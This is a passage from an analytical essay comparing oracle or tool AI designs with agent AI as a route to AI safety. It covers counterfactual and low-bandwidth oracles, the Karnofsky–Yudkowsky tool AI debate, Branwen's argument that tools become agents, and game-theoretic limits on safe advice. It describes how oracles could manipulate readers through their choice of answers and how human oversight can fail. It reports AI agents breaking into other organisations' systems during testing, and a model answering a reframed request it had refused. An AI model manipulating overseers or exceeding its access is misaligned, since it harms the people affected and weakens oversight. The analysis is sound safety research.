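The third premise is weaker than Bob's account of MIRI's work suggests. Software engineers often know exactly what they want to prove, such as that an encryption program never leaks its key or that the program confining an AI agent cannot be escaped. A single bit reporting "valid" would then be enough. Such proofs would leave a hostile AI fewer computers to break into, though they would not stop anyone from building one.

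The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Bob calls the standard he has in mind a *pivotal achievement*. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. He argues that if an oracle is only 0.01% safer than such a genie, the added safety cannot justify giving up that protection.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups are building powerful AIs, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 40%. If one group builds a perfectly safe oracle instead and nothing else changes, the risk falls only to 37%, which supports Bob. But if the oracle's research helps the other nine groups halve their own risks, the total falls to about 20%, even though the oracle stops none of them and so is not pivotal. A genie that reliably stopped the other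 nine would be safer only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were below 20%. Someone who doubts that anyone can build such a genie soon should therefore prefer the oracle.

Bob's premise becomes stronger over longer periods, because the other nine groups keep building. A 20% risk every five years would compound to 67% over 25 years. Eventually something has to bring the recurring risk close to zero, and an oracle could help do that without being enough on its own.

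### What a limited system could still contribute

Scientific answers are valuable even if they don't affect anyone else's AI. If compound 417 slows lung disease, finding that out helps patients. Alice makes the same point about mathematics, which she thinks her box could advance more than people would in two hundred years. Bob replies that people who like a project tend to describe it as one more contribution to a large pool and then treat it as decisive. This is a fair objection to calling the box a solution to AI risk, but the box's answers could still help treat disease.

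Advice on alignment research bears more directly on the risk. Karnofsky thought a tool AI might help so much with designing safe agents that earlier theoretical work would be unnecessary. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent. Bob's worry about smuggled designs applies here, since a long answer about AI design could contain a flaw that nobody notices. The contest entry in which an oracle picks one criticism from a team's own list avoids most of that danger. It also suits the work Bob describes better than a theorem prover does, because it helps researchers decide what to work on.

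A guardrail such as LawZero's could lower the risk from other groups' systems, as in the example with ten groups, but only if those groups install it and leave it switched on.

### Comparing the designs

Each design suits a different kind of question. Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest* that users of the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles can't ask whatever they like or clarify terms in a long discussion.

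| Design | Questions it suits | What users give up | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Choices among options that people have listed and vetted | Explanations, and any option nobody listed | Each listed answer is very unlikely to cause disaster |
| Query budget with resets | Questions that people can write out in full beforehand | Follow-up questions and help that builds on earlier answers | The permitted answers are safe in combination |
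| Counterfactual oracle | Forecasts that a program can score later | Some of the answers, and forecasts that allow for readers' reactions | The system optimises only for the current episode and cannot affect the draw |
| Set-valued oracle | Forecasts that depend on how readers react | A single number, in many cases | The system can estimate reactions to answers that nobody receives |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities of precisely stated claims | Answers that the guardrail blocks, and training on what works in practice | Training rarely produces dangerous predictors, and the data reveal the hazards |
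| Provability oracle | Whether a chosen formal statement has a proof | Everything outside mathematics, and the proof itself | The checker is sound, and the statement says what people meant |

Most of these designs choose among or assess possibilities that people have to supply. This is a serious limitation for the research group if none of its 1,024 compounds works, because it then needs a new molecule. The group could write a program that generates a million molecules, queries the Scientist AI about each and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, but it would also combine a predictor that Bengio and colleagues designed to have no goals with a search for whatever scores best, and their safety argument does not cover that combination.

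### When something carries out every answer

Wei Dai's contest entry "Superintelligent Agents" turns a counterfactual oracle into an agent:

1. A program asks the oracle what action a committee of people would recommend next.
2. If the draw spares the answer, the program carries out the action.
3. If the draw erases the answer, the committee makes its own recommendation, which the program uses to score the oracle's prediction.
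4. The program asks again.

The committee can also recommend further questions. For example, it might have the program ask what would happen after each of several actions, and then what the committee would choose if it knew those predictions. After an erasure, people would have to take the action in question and record or score the results. Dai observed that the arrangement would in effect be a kind of quantilizer.

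Every step follows the rules for a counterfactual oracle, but the combination acts on the world continually. If the program queries the oracle once a minute and the erasure rate is 1%, it acts on 1,440 decisions a day, of which the committee makes about 14. If the oracle predicts the committee's choice correctly 99.9% of the time, there is about a 76% chance each day that the program does at least one thing the committee would not have chosen. The bound on sequences of answers does not help with so many replies.

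Putting a person between the oracle and the action may not change this. Dai compared his design with the entry in which the oracle predicts a message from the users' future selves, since that message might tell them what to do. He thought the main difference was speed, because his design connected the answers directly to machinery, while the other kept a human in the loop. A research group that has followed 200 recommendations in a row is working much like Dai's program, only more slowly. A human reader is a safeguard only if they can recognise a bad answer and refuse it. The group could test this by slipping in a few recommendations that it knows are bad and counting how many its staff carry out.

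### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky debated whether a "tool" that displays its plans is much safer than an agent that executes them. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The Institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that matched human values. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred leading experts had checked its design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool lets people see what a plan would do before they act on it.

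He also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because almost all existing software could run that way. He answered the objection that a tool must act to collect data by saying that the tool could treat its data as fixed and tell people what other data would be useful. If people used a tool to improve its own program, they could end the process after a set number of rounds.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky concentrated on the parts of the design that Karnofsky had described in plain English. No program can examine every possible plan, so a tool has to search selectively, and its recommendation depends partly on which plans its search method finds easily. The tool also has to explain its plan to people, who may be unable to check it. If it prints a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, they may be unable to confirm even that the protein will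 fold as predicted. Designers could instruct the tool to choose plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on readers. A commenter had illustrated the danger with a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. A tool that scores answers by their results might tell the patient that death is certain, because it predicts that the patient will then give up and die, which would end the disease at no cost.

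Karnofsky tried to answer this objection in the comments with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it by a fixed method that pursued no goal. People would ask about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI only predicts its own future sensory data, by combining a huge number of programs whose internal workings nobody understands. Nothing in it is labelled "patient" or "hospital", so a fixed printing method would have nothing to translate. The reporter in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge faces a similar difficulty.

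Yudkowsky was right that "display the plan" leaves out most of the engineering work. His objection is strongest when a tool chooses its explanations for their effects, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent. Karnofsky was also right about feedback, since seeing a proposed plan first is useful even when people understand only part of it. But under his own definition, replacing "display" with "execute" in the last step of the program turns a tool into an agent, so the protection is easy to remove. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, made this point and doubted that tools would remain tools for long.

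### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen gave this prediction an economic basis in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that people want directions in order to arrive somewhere, and an agent can deliver that result directly, without waiting for anyone. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The overseer also becomes less useful as the software improves. In chess competitions that paired people with computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

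Keeping a person involved slows some tasks far more than others. A one-second human check would ruin a program that trades within microseconds. A research group that spends a day discussing a compound before an eighteen-month trial adds only about 0.2% to the total time. Restricting a system to answers therefore reduces its usefulness much more in work done almost entirely inside computers than in work limited by slow physical processes, such as clinical trials and construction.

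Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which parts of a problem to use computing power on and when to stop. It can also refrain from acting, so given enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. However, many of his examples are choices inside a program, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and an oracle can make those without acting on the outside world. His argument is stronger against systems that cannot run experiments or gather new data.

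*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool could become an agent without commercial pressure. Someone asks the tool for the best plan that uses the available resources. The tool itself may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

By late 2026, the leading companies were selling tool-using agents that work for hours with little supervision. This largely confirms Branwen's economic prediction and counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, attributes the change to user demand. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

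The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get much of their general knowledge by learning to predict existing text, without taking any action. The same model can then answer questions or run as an agent, depending on the software around it, much as Karnofsky described. But OpenAI used agents even for its Navier–Stokes proof, where the only product was a text. That suggests agents have an advantage in producing answers as well as in acting on them. It does not show that the advantage is unavoidable, because nobody has trained a pure predictor with comparable resources for the same task.

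### Advice that attackers can use

Even an oracle with no goals of its own has to answer people who have them. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a sufficiently capable AI could always find advice that helps defenders without helping attackers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it described the tactics when they asked what a hostile coworker might do to them.

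They model a single encounter between a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI has no computational limits and gives both players the same advice. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Under these assumptions, the AI cannot meet two conditions at once:

- In every game, its advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
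- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.

The result covers almost all zero-sum games of this kind, except special cases such as games with certain exact ties. A small example shows why. A hospital has one guard, £3 million of drugs in its pharmacy and £1 million of equipment in its laboratory. A thief will break into one of them and will succeed only if the guard is in the other. The oracle advises guarding the pharmacy three-quarters of the time, at random. The thief then knows that the best defence uses both locations, so he can look for the probability *q* of attacking the pharmacy at which the hospital's expected loss is the same wherever the guard stands. This means 3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is a quarter. He could have solved this game without help, but in a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones the best strategy uses, and the advice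 reveals them.

A hospital that follows the advice keeps its average loss to at most £750,000, whatever the thief knows or does. The harm in this theorem therefore falls mainly on hospitals that never heard the advice. If the thief attacks the pharmacy a quarter of the time, he expects to take £750,000 from any of them, however they place their guards.

Mattsson and colleagues also study players who lack information instead of computing power. In one game, two people, one of them the defender, search for a treasure that is in one of two places. Telling only the defender where it is raises her expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while telling both players leaves it at 1/2. In another game, an AI can raise the defender's payoff to 3/4 by publishing some facts and withholding others, although publishing everything would not help her.

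A well-meaning oracle can make the person it serves worse off. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes only a minor attack, leaving her a payoff of 2. If she is strong and her AI can prove it, the AI will do so, because the proof deters the attack and raises her payoff to 3. But if the AI stays silent, the attacker infers that she is weak and makes a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. This happens only because the AI cannot commit in advance to saying nothing. Operators could make that commitment for it by refusing to let anyone ask the question, for example with a public list of forbidden questions. The example proves that such games exist but doesn't show that they are common.

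These results apply most directly to an oracle that anyone can consult. Operators could avoid the theorem's conclusion by vetting users or encrypting each answer for its recipient. They could also have the oracle ask follow-up questions that only a real victim should be able to answer, although an attacker may learn to fake the replies. Or the oracle could give deliberately imperfect advice, but Mattsson and colleagues note that market pressure discourages developers from making a product less useful to honest customers.

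### Owners and their competitors

Vetting users gives the owner power over everybody who is turned away. Mattsson and colleagues point out that access to an oracle is a valuable resource and that no real system could serve everyone.

Even severe limits on an oracle's answers may do little to limit the power it gives its owner. Suppose a fund asks a low-bandwidth oracle one question a month, with 32 permitted answers, and each reply helps it earn 5%. In five years, the fund receives 300 bits, less than a short text message holds, and multiplies its money almost 19 times. The short list of answers protects the fund from the oracle, but other investors are still exposed to the fund's advantage. A government that asked which of 32 officials was planning to resign could gain a similar advantage over its opponents. Protecting outsiders requires limits on the owner, such as outside approval of the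 questions, publication after a delay, or shared access.

Competition makes those limits harder to keep. Karnofsky considered the objection that somebody would build an agent to gain power before rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that one careful developer's choice to build a tool instead of an agent does not restrain the others.

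*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth an economy would give up by using AI only as a tool. In the model's "Tool World", AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can replace them and copy itself. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Extreme cases pull up the average. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations.

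Sytsma does not offer these figures as a prediction. Much of the gap follows from the definitions, because the human population limits growth with tools but not with agents. The model also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition costs little. He calculates that safety or other benefits outside the model would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, on average, to justify staying with tools. If future losses count as much as present ones, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed 30 years of output would be an expected loss of 3 years of GDP, which is above that range. However, a company that built agents would keep much of the extra income, while the catastrophe would fall on everyone. The company could therefore profit from switching to agents even when society would be better off with oracles.
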